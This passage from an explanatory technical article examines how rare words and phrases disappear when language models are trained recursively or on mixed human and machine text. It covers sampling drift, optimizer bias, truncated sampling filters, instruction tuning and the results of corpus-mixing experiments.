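Le tested more directly whether drift alone explains the loss in trigram models. Alongside each lineage, Le ran a simulation that drew each word from the previous corpus's word counts, ignoring context, and had no adjustable settings. After twelve generations, rare-word coverage relative to generation 0 was 20% on Darwin and 18% on Herman Melville's *Moby-Dick*, in both the simulation and the trigram lineage. The two never differed by more than 3 percentage points in any generation, including in runs that received fresh human text. Sampling therefore accounts for almost all of the rare-word loss in whole-word trigram models, and the models' use of context hardly affects it.

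Drift also removes unwanted rare forms. In a smaller experiment, Riis added spelling variants to Austen's text at a rate of 0.5% and ran the same procedure. The number of variants fell and the standard spellings became more common, but Austen's own rare words also declined. Sampling removes both misspellings and unusual words because both are rare.

### Why phrases disappear faster than words

In Riis's experiments, three-word sequences disappeared faster than words at every replacement level. A sequence can never be more common than its rarest word, and is usually much rarer. "Went", "down" and "the" each occur thousands of times in a large corpus, but "went down the" may occur only a few times, and many sequences of ordinary words occur just once. Sequences are therefore far more likely than words to start with a single occurrence, and they disappear if the random sample misses it.

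As a rough check, the formula for single occurrences predicts that 14% of items that occur once at the start will survive twelve generations. Under full replacement, 17% to 21% of three-word sequences survived, which is not much higher, as expected if most of them initially occurred only once or twice.

A lost sequence can also be hard to recover even when all its words are still common. Suppose "the curious incident" disappears from the latest corpus, but "the curious" still occurs there before other nouns. Because the context "the curious" is still present, the trigram model does not fall back on a shorter one. It samples the next word from the nouns that follow "the curious" in that corpus, which no longer include "incident".

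### How long a word is likely to last

Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, derived bounds on how long words survive under full replacement. For a word that starts with $\lambda$ occurrences, the chance of still being present after $k$ generations is at least

$$1-e^{-\lambda g_k}, \qquad \frac{1}{k}\le g_k\le\frac{3}{k}.$$

The number $g_k$ comes from the same recursion as before, since $g_k=1-q(k-1)$. The expression is nearly exact for rare words, and exact if the length of each corpus is also random, with a Poisson distribution. Suresh and colleagues compared this expression with simulations of word-sequence models trained on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, in which each generation produced 1 million tokens. The number of distinct words stayed close to the prediction, even for models that used context.

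Because $g_k$ shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/k$, the time needed to forget a word grows roughly in proportion to its original count. Each additional occurrence adds a little under three generations to the time it takes for the word to be more likely gone than not. Suresh and colleagues find this fairly reassuring, since a relatively frequent word could take a very large number of generations to forget. They are right about such words, as a word that starts with 1,000 occurrences would have an even chance of lasting about 2,900 generations. But a word that starts with one occurrence is more likely gone than not after two generations, and such words can make up half the vocabulary of a corpus.

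Seddik, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?*, calculated the time until a much more extreme outcome, which they call total collapse. They considered a single context, such as "the ship went down in the", and asked how long it takes until only one continuation is left. Let $n$ be the number of examples of the context in each generation, $s$ the number of possible continuations and $H_0$ the chance that two continuations drawn at random at the start differ. If $T$ is the number of generations until total collapse, its expected value satisfies

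$$\frac{s}{s-1}\,H_0 \le \frac{\mathbb{E}[T]-1}{n-1} \le n\,H_0.$$

If a context has four equally likely continuations, $H_0$ is 0.75. The average time to total collapse is then between 100 and about 7,400 generations with 100 examples per generation, and between 5 and 16 with five examples. In simulations by Seddik and colleagues, the time grew roughly in proportion to the number of examples $n$, which suggests that the upper bound is much too high for large $n$.

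These bounds don't show when the first rare continuation disappears, which can happen in the first generation. They are more informative about phrases, because most long contexts occur only a few times in any corpus. For those contexts, the possible continuations can shrink to one within a few generations, long before any common word is at risk of disappearing. Each continuation's chance of being the last one left equals its original probability, so the survivor is usually a common one.

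### How smoothing changes the loss

All these results assume that a word absent from the training corpus has a probability of zero. Many models relax this assumption through smoothing, which reserves some probability for words or sequences that the corpus lacks, so a lost word can return.

Suppose a model of the imaginary book reserves 1% of its probability and spreads it evenly over the original list of 10,000 words. In a new text of 94,000 tokens, each lost word would have an expected count of 0.094, which gives it a 9% chance of reappearing in any one generation. A word that reappeared could then be drawn again based on its new count. Because the reserved probability is spread evenly, a lost word's chance of returning doesn't depend on how often people use it. If the list also contained 90,000 misspellings, that chance would fall to 0.9%, and nine-tenths of the reserved probability would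 go to the misspellings.

Smoothing is like genetic mutation, which can bring back a lost variant but also produces useless ones. Gilestro observed both effects in neural networks that generated sequences and then trained on them. The networks gave some probability to items that had never appeared in their training data, so they lost items more slowly than drift predicts but also kept spurious ones. Counting the surviving items overstated how well these networks preserved the original distribution, because a network could keep every item and still give many of them the wrong frequencies. Gilestro therefore used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones and heavily penalises giving too little probability to items that really occur. An image-generating network in the same study had the opposite bias, concentrating on the most common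 kinds of image and losing the rare ones faster than drift predicts.

A single lineage of language models can lose more rare words than drift predicts at first and fewer later. Le repeated the comparison with OPT-125m, restarting from the model's original weights in every generation and training it only on its predecessor's output. Drift alone would have left 78% of the rare words in generation 0's corpus after the first round of copying, but only 75% remained. By the tenth generation, the prediction was 33% and the actual figure was 59%. Le suggests that the original weights, which came from training on a much larger body of text, kept supplying words that the corpus had lost. That cannot explain why the first round lost more words than sampling alone would.

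## Why language models write rare words less often than people do

Language models tend to lose more rare words than they would by chance alone. They learn less accurately where rare words belong than where common ones do, and the software that picks each next word usually discards improbable candidates. Further training to turn a model into an assistant can also narrow its vocabulary. Discarding improbable candidates is the best documented of these causes, and it can prevent a word from ever appearing in a given context.

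### What a model learns about rare words

Training lowers a model's loss, which is the natural logarithm of its perplexity. Every token in the corpus counts towards the loss, and most tokens belong to common words. In *Exploiting Vocabulary Frequency Imbalance in Language Model Pre-training*, the 2,500 most frequent words accounted for nearly 75% of the total loss of small models with 85 million parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). These words made up about the same share of the text.

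A model of limited size cannot match the probability of every word in its training corpus, and improving its predictions of a common word lowers the average loss far more than the same improvement on a rare one. A flexible enough model would still learn the corpus's probabilities, so the imbalance between common and rare words does not by itself make a model under-use rare words.

In the same experiments, enlarging the list of subword tokens from 24,000 to 196,000 lowered the average loss slightly, from 3.179 to 3.136 nats, but raised the loss on the 20,000 rarest words from 11.18 to 13.40. The models with the longer list therefore gave those words only about a ninth as much probability, a decline that the average loss hid. A longer list gives more rare words their own token, and the model has few examples from which to learn each one. Models with 450 million parameters showed the same pattern.

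Kar (2026) showed in *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens* that the training method can also push the probabilities of rare tokens below their true frequencies. A model learns from one batch of text at a time. Each batch that lacks a rare token lowers the token's score a little, and each batch that contains it raises the score a lot. Under plain gradient descent, these changes balance when the token's probability equals its frequency. Adam, the method that most developers use, divides each change by a running estimate of how large recent changes have been. That estimate peaks just after the token appears, so it shrinks the one large increase more than the many small decreases that follow, and the changes balance at a lower probability.

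For a simplified relative of Adam, and a token that appears at regular intervals, Kar derived the ratio between the learned probability and the true frequency. When the intervals are long, it is close to

$$\frac{\kappa}{2\,(e^{\kappa/2}-1)}, \qquad \kappa=\frac{1-\beta_2}{qB},$$

where $q$ is the token's frequency, $B$ the number of tokens in a batch and $\beta_2$ a setting that controls how slowly the running estimate fades. The ratio is 77% when $\kappa$ is 1, 22% when it is 5 and 3% when it is 10. In a small language model that learned an artificial language, Adam with $\beta_2=0.95$ gave rare tokens on average only about 7% of their true frequency. Raising $\beta_2$ to 0.999 almost removed the bias.

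The effect is probably small when developers train a large model from scratch. With $\beta_2=0.95$ and 4 million tokens in a batch, $\kappa$ exceeds 1 only for tokens that occur less than once in 80 million. Fine-tuning often uses much smaller batches. With 4,096 tokens in a batch, the threshold is about once in 82,000, and many ordinary subword tokens are rarer than that. Kar leaves open whether anyone could measure the effect in a large model.

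### Too little probability in the right places

Testing whether a model underestimates rare sentences requires knowing their true probabilities, which nobody knows for English. LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022), in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, therefore created an artificial language. They trained one GPT-2 model on 1.5 million sentences of web text and treated its output as the language, so they could calculate the exact probability of every sentence. They then trained other models on a million sentences from this language and tested them on 500,000 new ones.

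The new models gave most of the test sentences too little probability, and the error was larger for rarer sentences. Any imperfect model must underestimate log probability on average, because the mean of $\ln p_{\text{model}}-\ln p_{\text{true}}$ over sentences from the language is zero for a perfect model and negative for any other. The larger error on rarer sentences is more informative, though part of it may come from length, since longer sentences are usually less probable and have more places for errors to add up. More training data helped at first, but the improvement had levelled off by 30 million sentences.

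The missing probability went to malformed sentences rather than to the most common ones. When LeBrun and colleagues damaged the test sentences by swapping, deleting, inserting and replacing tokens at random, up to 30 times each, the models gave the badly damaged versions too much probability. A model like this underestimates the probability of rare expressions in suitable contexts and overestimates that of odd, misplaced ones, so its error is not simply a preference for common words.

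A later paper, *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025), reports a similar result for much larger models, with up to 72 billion parameters. It tested base models, which are trained only to predict the next token, and compared each model's average uncertainty about its next token while writing with its average loss on human text. The two should be equal, but on Wikipedia articles and short stories the uncertainty was higher, and the gap grew as the text got longer. Text sampled from a base model without any filter is therefore too random.

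Cao and colleagues propose that a model occasionally writes a token it saw only once in training, then has to continue from an unfamiliar context, makes further mistakes and drifts off course. If word frequencies fall with rank $r$ as $1/r^{\alpha}$, the chance of writing such a token shrinks with the number of training tokens $m$ as $m^{1/\alpha-1}$. A thousand times as much training data would therefore only halve the chance for the short stories, where $\alpha$ was 1.114, but would cut it to a tenth for computer code, where $\alpha$ was 1.5. In practice, larger models also improved only slightly on text and somewhat more on code.

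Given these results, a base model may write plenty of rare words in total but fewer of the ones that people would have written at that point. That would fit the ordinary language model in *Open CDLM*, which used more distinct words than people did but only 54% of the distinct words that people used. Diffusion language models, which start from noise and refine all the words of a passage together, used only 20% to 51% of them.

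### How sampling discards improbable words

Developers deal with this excess randomness by making improbable tokens less likely or by removing them before each draw. Lowering the temperature does the first. Truncated sampling does the second, and it has several common forms:

- Top-k keeps the $k$ most probable tokens.
- Top-p keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$.
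- Min-p keeps every token whose probability is at least a fixed fraction of the top token's.

The software then scales up the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1.

Suppose a model has written "the boat was lost in the" and has six candidates for the next word.

| Next word | Model's own probability | Top-p 0.9 | Temperature 0.7 | Temperature 0.7, then top-p 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
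| storm | 50% | 52.6% | 62.4% | 66.6% |
| fog | 25% | 26.3% | 23.2% | 24.7% |
| gale | 12% | 12.6% | 8.1% | 8.7% |
| squall | 8% | 8.4% | 4.6% | 0 |
| tempest | 3% | 0 | 1.1% | 0 |
| maelstrom | 2% | 0 | 0.6% | 0 |

With top-p at 0.9, the filter keeps the most likely words until their probabilities add up to at least 90%. The first three words total 87% and "squall" brings the total to 95%, so the filter keeps four words and drops "tempest" and "maelstrom".

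A temperature of 0.7 widens every gap in probability without removing any words. A word that was 100 times as likely as another becomes about 720 times as likely ($100^{1/0.7}$). If the software applies the temperature before the filter, the effects combine. "Storm", "fog" and "gale" then make up almost 94% of the total probability, so the filter removes "squall" too.

A longer text is less likely to miss a rare word by chance, but the filter excludes "maelstrom" from this context however much text the model writes. The word can still appear where it ranks higher, such as after "the whirling waters of the". Words made of several subword tokens are more likely to be excluded, because every token has to pass the filter.

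### The Word Coverage Score

In *Lost in Sampling*, Awad, Conde and colleagues measured how often these filters exclude words that human authors used. They picked 100 English words at random from ranks 10,000 to 40,000 in a list of web word frequencies. Many are familiar, such as "scattered", "profitable", "deliberately" and "crimson". For each word, they found ten passages in old books that contain it, gave a model the 256 tokens before the word, and checked whether every piece of the word would have passed the filter. The Word Coverage Score is the share of the 1,000 passages in which every piece would have passed.

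Between 22% and 57% of the words were unreachable in all ten of their passages at the settings that developers recommend or ship as defaults, or at the nearest settings tested.

| Model | Sampling settings | Words unreachable in all ten passages | Word Coverage Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E4B (base) | top-p 0.95, top-k 64, temperature 1.0 | 22% | 17.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | top-p 0.9, temperature 0.7 | 31% | 23.0% |
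| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | top-p 0.95, temperature 0.7 | 37% | 16.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | top-p 0.8, top-k 20, temperature 0.7 | 43% | 14.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | top-p 0.8, top-k 20, temperature 0.7 | 48% | 12.4% |
| Gemma-4-E4B-it (tuned) | top-p 0.95, top-k 64, temperature 1.0 | 57% | 5.9% |

Awad and colleagues call the unreachable words "erased", but ten passages are far too few to show that a model would never write a word. If every word had the same 5.9% chance of being reachable in any passage, 54% of the words would be unreachable in all ten by chance, close to the 57% found for the tuned Gemma model. With 100 passages per word, almost none would be unreachable in every passage. Chance explains less of the result for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where the same calculation gives 7% but the actual figure was 31%. Some words must be much harder to reach than others in that model, and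 these could also be missing from a much larger body of text.

A model that has learned well can also get a low score. Top-p at 0.8 discards up to 20% of the probability at every step, so even if a model's probabilities were exactly right, human authors would often choose words that the filter removes, especially rare ones.

The test covers only English and models with fewer than 20 billion parameters. It counts a word as reachable even if the temperature has cut its probability to almost nothing, so Awad and colleagues regard their figures as a lower bound on the loss. That holds for the passages they tested, but those come from books published before 1919, in a style that current models seldom write, and the same words might be easier to reach in modern prose.

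### What instruction tuning and distillation change

A base model continues text. Developers tune it to answer questions and follow instructions by training it on examples of good answers, and usually also on human judgements of which of two answers is better. Awad and colleagues compared base models with their tuned versions under the same filters. On average, tuning lowered the share of words reachable in at least one passage from 74.0% to 72.8%, and the Word Coverage Score from 29.0% to 27.7%.

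This average effect is small, and the results for individual models went in opposite directions. Tuning made more words reachable in Gemma-3-12B but far fewer in Gemma-4-E4B, whose score fell from 17.3% to 5.9% at its default settings. A fall of that size in one of the seven pairs would lower the average score by 1.6 percentage points, more than the whole observed difference. Most of the other pairs lost a little, so tuning probably reduces vocabulary as a rule, but how much depends on what the developer does.

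Distillation, which trains one model on the output of another, usually stronger one, may have a similar effect. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B is the Qwen2.5-14B base model trained further on the written reasoning of a larger DeepSeek model, and it lost noticeably more words than the base model. But this is only one pair of models, so the extra loss could come from this particular training set rather than from distillation in general.

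Other comparisons also find that tuning narrows what models write, although they measure different things. Cao and colleagues found that tuning made models worse at predicting human text and less random, to the point that the largest tuned models were no longer random enough. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) found that, in every pair of models, the base model continued Reddit conversations in more varied ways than its tuned version. That experiment compared several continuations of the same conversation, so it shows that tuned models repeat themselves more, but not that their whole vocabulary is smaller.

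Tuning could remove rare words by making models leave out specifics. In the news paragraphs that Gude and colleagues studied, the newer, tuned models tended to avoid details such as names, dates and measurements, possibly because this reduces the risk of stating false facts. Names are a large source of rare words in journalism. The older base models used a wider range of grammatical word classes than the journalists did, so a narrow range is not inherent to language models.

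Larger models don't seem to solve the problem. In *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, human answers scored 89.15 for word variety, while answers from small, medium and large models scored 82.30, 80.27 and 82.01. The differences between model sizes were not significant. Schaffelder and Gatt suggest that instruction tuning may constrain all these models' answers in the same way.

### The words that models over-use

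When some words lose probability, others must gain it. The best-known gains are in words such as "delve" and "intricate", which became a sign of machine-written text. *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025) measured such gains by having the base and tuned versions of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model continue nearly 10,000 medical abstracts from 2020, given the first half of each. Each version produced more than 2 million words.

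| Word | Base model, per million words | Tuned model, per million words |
|---|---|---|
| underscore (verb) | 4.3 | 124.9 |
| firstly | 2.4 | 119.2 |
| secondly | 6.1 | 103.4 |
| generalizability | 2.4 | 78.5 |
| nuanced | 0.6 | 51.4 |

The tuned model used 814 words significantly more often than the base model did, and it used 813 of them more often than the human authors did in the second halves of their abstracts. The exact ratios for the rarest words are unreliable, because 0.6 per million is only about one occurrence in the base model's text. But the tuned model wrote "nuanced" more than 100 times, which is hard to explain by chance.

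Human preferences are a likely cause. Juzek and Ward showed people pairs of machine-written abstracts of similar length, one with many of the favoured words and one with few. In about 4,000 ratings, people chose the version with more of these words 52.4% of the time. This preference is slight, but training on many thousands of judgements could turn it into a strong habit. The abstracts in a pair may have differed in other ways, and the two Llama versions differ in more than their training on human preferences. *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024), an earlier paper, also considered the original training data, the design of the models and the request for scientific prose as possible causes, and warned that it would be hard to tell how much each contributed.

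The 19 words with the largest relative increases in Juzek and Ward's list make up only about 0.07% of the tuned model's text. Many of them are rare in human writing, so tuning can make some uncommon words much more frequent while others decline. Larger shifts appear in the share of the text taken up by the most common words.

### The precedent in machine translation

Machine translation researchers measured such a shift before the current chatbots existed. In *Lost in Translation*, Vanmassenhove, Shterionov and Way (2019) trained systems on about 1.5 million sentence pairs from the proceedings of the European Parliament. They then had the systems translate their own training text, so unfamiliar material could not explain any missing words.

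The original English side of the English–Spanish data had 113,692 different words. When a Transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, translated the Spanish side into English, its version had only 40,629. A translation by an older type of neural network had 27,349. Almost all the lost words were rare. When the Transformer translated English into French, about 70% of the words with below-average frequency (87,558 words) disappeared, but only three of the roughly 6,700 more frequent words did.

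Translation systems usually look for the most probable translation instead of drawing one at random, which reduces rare words more than truncated sampling does. If a system learns that "picture" becomes "imagen" in 60% of similar sentences and "foto" in 10%, it may write "imagen" every time. In the Spanish output, all the systems used "imagen" for "picture" more often than the human translators had, and the least common alternatives disappeared.

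These first systems worked with whole words, which made rare ones harder to produce. *Machine Translationese* (Vanmassenhove, Shterionov and Gwilliam, 2021), a follow-up that used subword tokens, found a smaller but consistent shift toward the most common words. The 1,000 most common words made up 79.80% of the original French text and 82.01% of the Transformer's translation, a gain of 2.21 percentage points. Words outside the top 2,000 fell from 13.61% to 11.75%, which accounts for 1.86 points of that gain. The rest came from a decline in the second thousand most common words.

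Yang and Nicolai (2023), in *Neural Machine Translation Data Generation and Augmentation using ChatGPT*, found a similar imbalance in text that ChatGPT wrote for training translation systems. Compared with transcripts of TED talks, its German and Galician sentences and their English translations had much lower type-token ratios, and many of the most frequent words appeared even more often. The method probably increased the difference, because Yang and Nicolai had ChatGPT choose up to 1,200 nouns and verbs and then asked it for 100 sentences on each, so a small set of subjects recurred throughout the corpus.

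## What happens as the machine-written share of one training corpus rises

Machine-written text lacks rare words partly by chance and partly because models under-use them. When a developer mixes this text with human writing, the human part can still supply the missing words. So a fairly common word stays in the corpus until the machine-written share is very high, but the rarest words begin to disappear as soon as machine text starts to replace human text.

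### The chance that a word is missing from a mixed corpus

Suppose a corpus has $N$ tokens, of which a share $s$ is machine-written, and a certain word has frequency $p$ in human text and $q$ in the machine text. The mixed corpus lacks the word only if both of its parts do, so the chance of that is

$$(1-p)^{(1-s)N}\,(1-q)^{sN}\;\approx\;\exp\!\big(-N[(1-s)p+sq]\big).$$

The expression in square brackets is the word's average frequency in the mix, and $N$ times that is its expected count. If the model used the word as often as people do, $q$ would equal $p$, and the expected count would not depend on the share $s$. For many rare words, $q$ is probably lower than $p$, since the default filters in *Lost in Sampling* often excluded words that human authors had used.

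The table compares a word that would occur ten times on average if people had written the whole corpus and once if a model had ($Np=10$, $Nq=1$) with a word that would occur a tenth as often in both kinds of text. The last column applies the same tenfold gap between human and model text to the imaginary book of 94,000 tokens from the earlier examples. It shows how many of the book's 9,000 words outside the top 1,000 would occur in a new mixed corpus of the same length.

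| Machine-written share | Absence of a word with $Np=10$, $Nq=1$ | Absence of a word with $Np=1$, $Nq=0.1$ | Rare-word coverage of the book |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.005% | 37% | 76% |
| 25% | 0.04% | 46% | 69% |
| 50% | 0.4% | 58% | 59% |
| 75% | 4% | 72% | 44% |
| 90% | 15% | 83% | 30% |
| 100% | 37% | 90% | 18% |

The more common word is nearly safe until the machine-written share passes 75%, but the rarer word has no such safe range. Coverage of the whole rare vocabulary falls faster as the share rises. It loses 7 percentage points between 0% and 25%, and 26 between 75% and 100%, but the total loss is already about 17 points at 50%. The tenfold gap is an assumption, and a smaller gap would make the values in all three columns change less.

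A word that never appears in the machine text has less than a 5% chance of being absent from the whole corpus as long as the machine-written share $s$ is below $1-3/c$, where $c$ is the word's expected number of occurrences in an all-human corpus of the same size. Below that limit, the remaining human text is expected to contain the word more than three times. The limit is 70% for a word with $c=10$ and 97% for one with $c=100$.

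Large training corpora therefore lose few words outright in a single run. In a trillion tokens, a word that people use once in 100 million has 10,000 expected occurrences, and a machine-written share of 99% would still leave about 100. A word's frequency falls well before the word disappears. In the half-and-half mix above, the more common word has only a 0.4% chance of being absent but has lost 45% of its occurrences. A model that learned the average frequencies of this mix would give the word 55% of its probability in human-written text.

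### Replacing human text and adding to it

The formula assumes a fixed budget, so every machine-written token replaces a human one. A developer can instead keep all the human text and add machine text to it. With $H$ human tokens and $M$ machine tokens, the chance that a word is absent is about $\exp(-(Hp+Mq))$, which cannot rise as $M$ grows.

Suppose the human text contains the more common word ten times on average and the developer adds nine times as much machine text. The corpus is then 90% machine-written, but the word's expected count is 19 and the chance that it is absent is about 6 in a billion. At a fixed budget, the same machine-written share gave a 15% chance. Readers can therefore infer little about a corpus's vocabulary from the fact that it is 90% machine-written unless they also know how much human text it contains.

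The word's frequency falls to 19% of the human level whether machine text is added to the human text or replaces it. The difference between the two methods also shrinks if the developer can train on only a fixed number of tokens. Training on a random part of the enlarged corpus then uses fewer human tokens than before, so the added text in effect replaces human text.

### Why more machine text cannot replace a missing tail

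If machine text never contains certain words, generating more of it will not supply them. In *A Tale of Tails*, Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) worked out the consequences for a very simple learner. Each item in their model has one right answer, which the learner gives if the item occurred at least once in its training data. Its error is the total probability of the items missing from that data.

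Suppose the item at rank $i$ has probability $Ci^{-\beta}$, as in Zipf's law with a general exponent, and the machine text contains only the $k$ most common items. However long the learner trains, it misses everything beyond rank $k$:

$$\sum_{i>k} C i^{-\beta}\;\approx\;\int_k^\infty Cx^{-\beta}\,dx\;=\;\frac{C}{\beta-1}\,k^{-(\beta-1)}.$$

It also misses some items by chance. In $T$ examples, the learner has seen most items with an expected count of at least one, which reach down to about rank $T^{1/\beta}$. Putting this rank in place of $k$ gives the error from sampling, so the total error, leaving out constants, is

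$$E\;\approx\;T^{-(\beta-1)/\beta}+k^{-(\beta-1)}.$$

Only the first term shrinks as the number of training examples, $T$, grows, so the second term sets a floor. With $\beta=1.5$ and a cut-off at rank $k=1{,}000$, the floor is 2.4%. Extra examples stop helping much once $T$ passes $k^\beta$, or about 32,000. Halving the floor would require a generator that reaches rank 4,000.

The derivation needs $\beta$ to be greater than 1, because otherwise the probabilities of an endless list would not add up to a finite total. Massaro's fitted slope of −1.59 for human text corresponds to $\beta=1.59$. The floor is very sensitive to $\beta$. With $\beta=1.1$, the same cut-off would remove 47% of the probability. A smaller $\beta$ thus means a heavier tail, although the paper states the reverse.

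A cut-off can come from truncated sampling or from the generator's own training. A generator trained on $T_0$ examples has learned items only down to about rank $T_0^{1/\beta}$, and the learner's error floor is then $T_0^{-(\beta-1)/\beta}$. The learner would have reached the same error by training on $T_0$ original examples, so even with unlimited output from the generator, it could not learn more than it would from the generator's own training data.

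Real sampling filters act on each context separately, so the result applies better to a word's use in particular contexts than to the word across all contexts. Dohmatob and colleagues found the same kind of floor when each token had many possible successors and the generator dropped the less likely ones. They also fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on Wikipedia passages in which a model had written the last 32 tokens, using a top-p of 0.9 and a temperature of 0.9. Adding more of these passages helped less than adding more of the original ones.

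Human text can remove the simple learner's floor. Items beyond the cut-off then come from the $(1-s)T$ human examples, and once $T$ exceeds roughly $k^\beta/(1-s)$, the error falls again as

$$E\;\approx\;\big[(1-s)T\big]^{-(1-1/\beta)}.$$

The human examples alone would give the same error. With the cut-off at rank 1,000, $\beta=1.5$ and 2% human text, progress stalls at about 32,000 examples and resumes at about 1.6 million. Machine text helps this learner when human examples are scarce, because it supplies common items that the human examples happen to lack.

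### When the two sources disagree

The simple learner can miss an answer but never learns a wrong one. Machine text can also change the frequencies of words that it shares with human text, and a fixed machine-written share may then cause an error that more data does not remove. Li and Zou (2026), in *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression*, proved this for a model that predicts a number as a weighted sum of its inputs. If the right weights are $w$ for human data and $w+\delta$ for synthetic data, training on a shuffled mix with a synthetic share $s$ moves the weights towards $w+s\delta$. This mismatch causes an error on human data proportional to $s^2$, so a 10% share causes 1% of the mismatch error from training on synthetic data alone, and a 50% share causes 25%. Training on the synthetic data first and the human data afterwards avoids this lasting error.

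In that proof, inputs from both sources look alike, so the model cannot determine which weights apply. A language model can often distinguish the sources because machine-written documents differ from human ones in style. Suppose people write a document $d$ with probability $P(d)$. If a share $s$ of a corpus's documents is machine-written, a document drawn at random from it is $d$ with probability at least $(1-s)P(d)$. The loss on the whole document would therefore be at most $-\ln(1-s)$ nats higher for a model that learned the mix perfectly than for a perfect model of human text. This limit is 1.4 nats at a share of 75%, which is negligible when spread over a thousand tokens, but there is no limit at 100%.

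An ideal model would therefore hardly get worse until the last human text was gone. Real models have limited size and data, so they should get worse earlier, but the steepest decline should still come at the end.

### GPT-2 on mixtures of Dolma and Cosmopedia

Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) report such a decline in *How to Synthesize Text Data without Model Collapse?*. They trained the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 from scratch on mixes of human and machine text, keeping the total length fixed. The human text came from Dolma, which contains web pages, code, Reddit posts, scientific papers and books. The machine text came from Cosmopedia, which was generated by Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct. They measured perplexity on human text from 22 domains and on Wikitext-103, a set of Wikipedia articles.

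| Machine-written share | First eleven domains | Other eleven domains | Wikitext-103 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20.99 | 22.59 | 34.55 |
| 25% | 22.06 | 23.91 | 36.32 |
| 50% | 23.48 | 25.09 | 38.65 |
| 75% | 27.60 | 28.64 | 42.95 |
| 100% | 51.93 | 47.87 | 128.05 |

In the first group, 79% of the total rise came as the machine-written share went from 75% to 100%. OLMo-237M, which has a different design, had a similar jump. Its perplexity on Wikitext-103 was 187 with no machine-written text, 367 at 75% and 1,606 at 100%.

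The human-written and machine-written collections differ in subject matter as well as authorship, so it is hard to say how much of the rise in perplexity comes from machine writing. Between the all-human and all-machine corpora, perplexity on the multilingual proceedings of the European Parliament rose more than fourfold, from 30.73 to 129.75. It nearly tripled on Enron's emails but rose only from 15.49 to 23.87 on biomedical papers from PubMed Central. A model trained on human-written English textbooks might also have done badly on emails and on parliamentary debates in other languages.

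The results also do not show whether the machine text harmed the model or only displaced human text. Zhu and colleagues report perplexity after each pass through a corpus of 8.4 billion tokens, so the mixes can be compared at equal amounts of human text. The model had trained on 8.4 billion human tokens after one pass through the all-human corpus, two passes through the half-and-half mix, or four passes through the mix that was 75% machine-written.

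| Test text | All human, 1 pass | 50% machine, 2 passes | 75% machine, 4 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikitext-103 | 43.62 | 43.15 | 43.42 |
| Falcon-RefinedWeb | 54.85 | 54.34 | 56.77 |
| C4 | 45.87 | 46.06 | 47.87 |
| RedPajama | 40.18 | 41.42 | 44.81 |
| mC4 | 61.00 | 62.48 | 65.31 |

The differences within each row are at most 12%. After a single pass, by contrast, the mix that was 75% machine-written had a perplexity of 58.66 on Wikitext-103, against 43.62 for the all-human corpus. Most of the damage in these runs therefore came from the missing human text, and little came from the machine text. The remaining gap may be because the model read the same 2.1 billion human tokens four times instead of 8.4 billion different ones.

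Zhu and colleagues use the term "coverage narrowing" for a reduced range of perplexities; they did not count lost words. Llama-3-8B's perplexity ranged from 1 to over 100 on human documents but only up to about 14 on machine-written ones. They also compared two-word sequences, which are closer to a measure of vocabulary, and found some much more frequent in Cosmopedia than in Dolma. Average scores on seven tests of reasoning and knowledge hardly changed, from 41.69 for the all-human corpus to 40.26 for the all-machine one, but a model this small scored close to chance on some of them.

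### Rephrased and textbook-style text

Kang and colleagues found that some mixes of human and synthetic text outperformed human text alone. They used Mistral-7B-Instruct to generate two main kinds of synthetic text from web pages. For rephrased text, the model rewrote a page either in the style of Wikipedia or as questions and answers. For textbook-style text, it outlined a ten-chapter book based on a page, then wrote each chapter from the outline without the page.

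Rephrasing should preserve more rare words than writing from an outline, because the generator's input includes the original words. In Kang and colleagues' example, a page advertises a part for an old Porsche. The Wikipedia-style version keeps "intercooler", "detonation" and "powder coated", though it shortens a list of twelve model years to "1978 to 1989". A model writing a chapter from an outline has to supply most of the words itself, so they come from its usual vocabulary. In the mixture formula, $q$ is probably much closer to $p$ for rephrased text.

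Kang and colleagues trained models with 1 billion parameters on different amounts of each mix and fitted curves to the results. Their fitted coefficients give these losses on human test text, mostly from the Pile, a collection with many kinds of writing:

| Training text, 100 billion tokens | Loss (nats per token) |
|---|---|
| Web text only | 2.96 |
| 33% Wikipedia-style rephrasing | 2.70 |
| 67% Wikipedia-style rephrasing | 2.72 |
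| Wikipedia-style rephrasing only | 2.97 |
| 33% textbook-style text | 2.88 |
| 67% textbook-style text | 3.05 |
| Textbook-style text only | 3.65 |

Replacing one-third of the web text with rephrased text lowered the loss considerably. With large amounts of data, this mix reached a given loss with one-fifth to one-tenth of the training that web text alone needed. Rephrased text on its own did no better than web text. Textbook-style text on its own did much worse, and a mix containing one-third textbook-style text did better than web text alone only after about 20 billion tokens.

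A finer search over about 400 more models put the best share of Wikipedia-style text near 30%. For questions and answers, the best share fell from about 50% in small runs to 30% in larger ones. For textbook-style text, it was often below 5% in small runs and rose with scale. The 30% figure is approximate because the search tested shares of 20% and 50% but nothing between them. Forecasts for much larger amounts of data are even less certain. For textbook-style text alone, one fitted curve predicts a higher eventual loss than for web text, and another predicts a lower one.

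Differences in the human text probably explain much of the contrast with Zhu's results. Dolma includes books, papers and code, as do Zhu's tests, so replacing part of it removed useful material. Kang's web text was unfiltered, so a rewritten page often replaced one that was badly written or full of menus and fragments. The machine text also differed, as Cosmopedia is closer to the textbook-style text that did poorly in Kang's runs.

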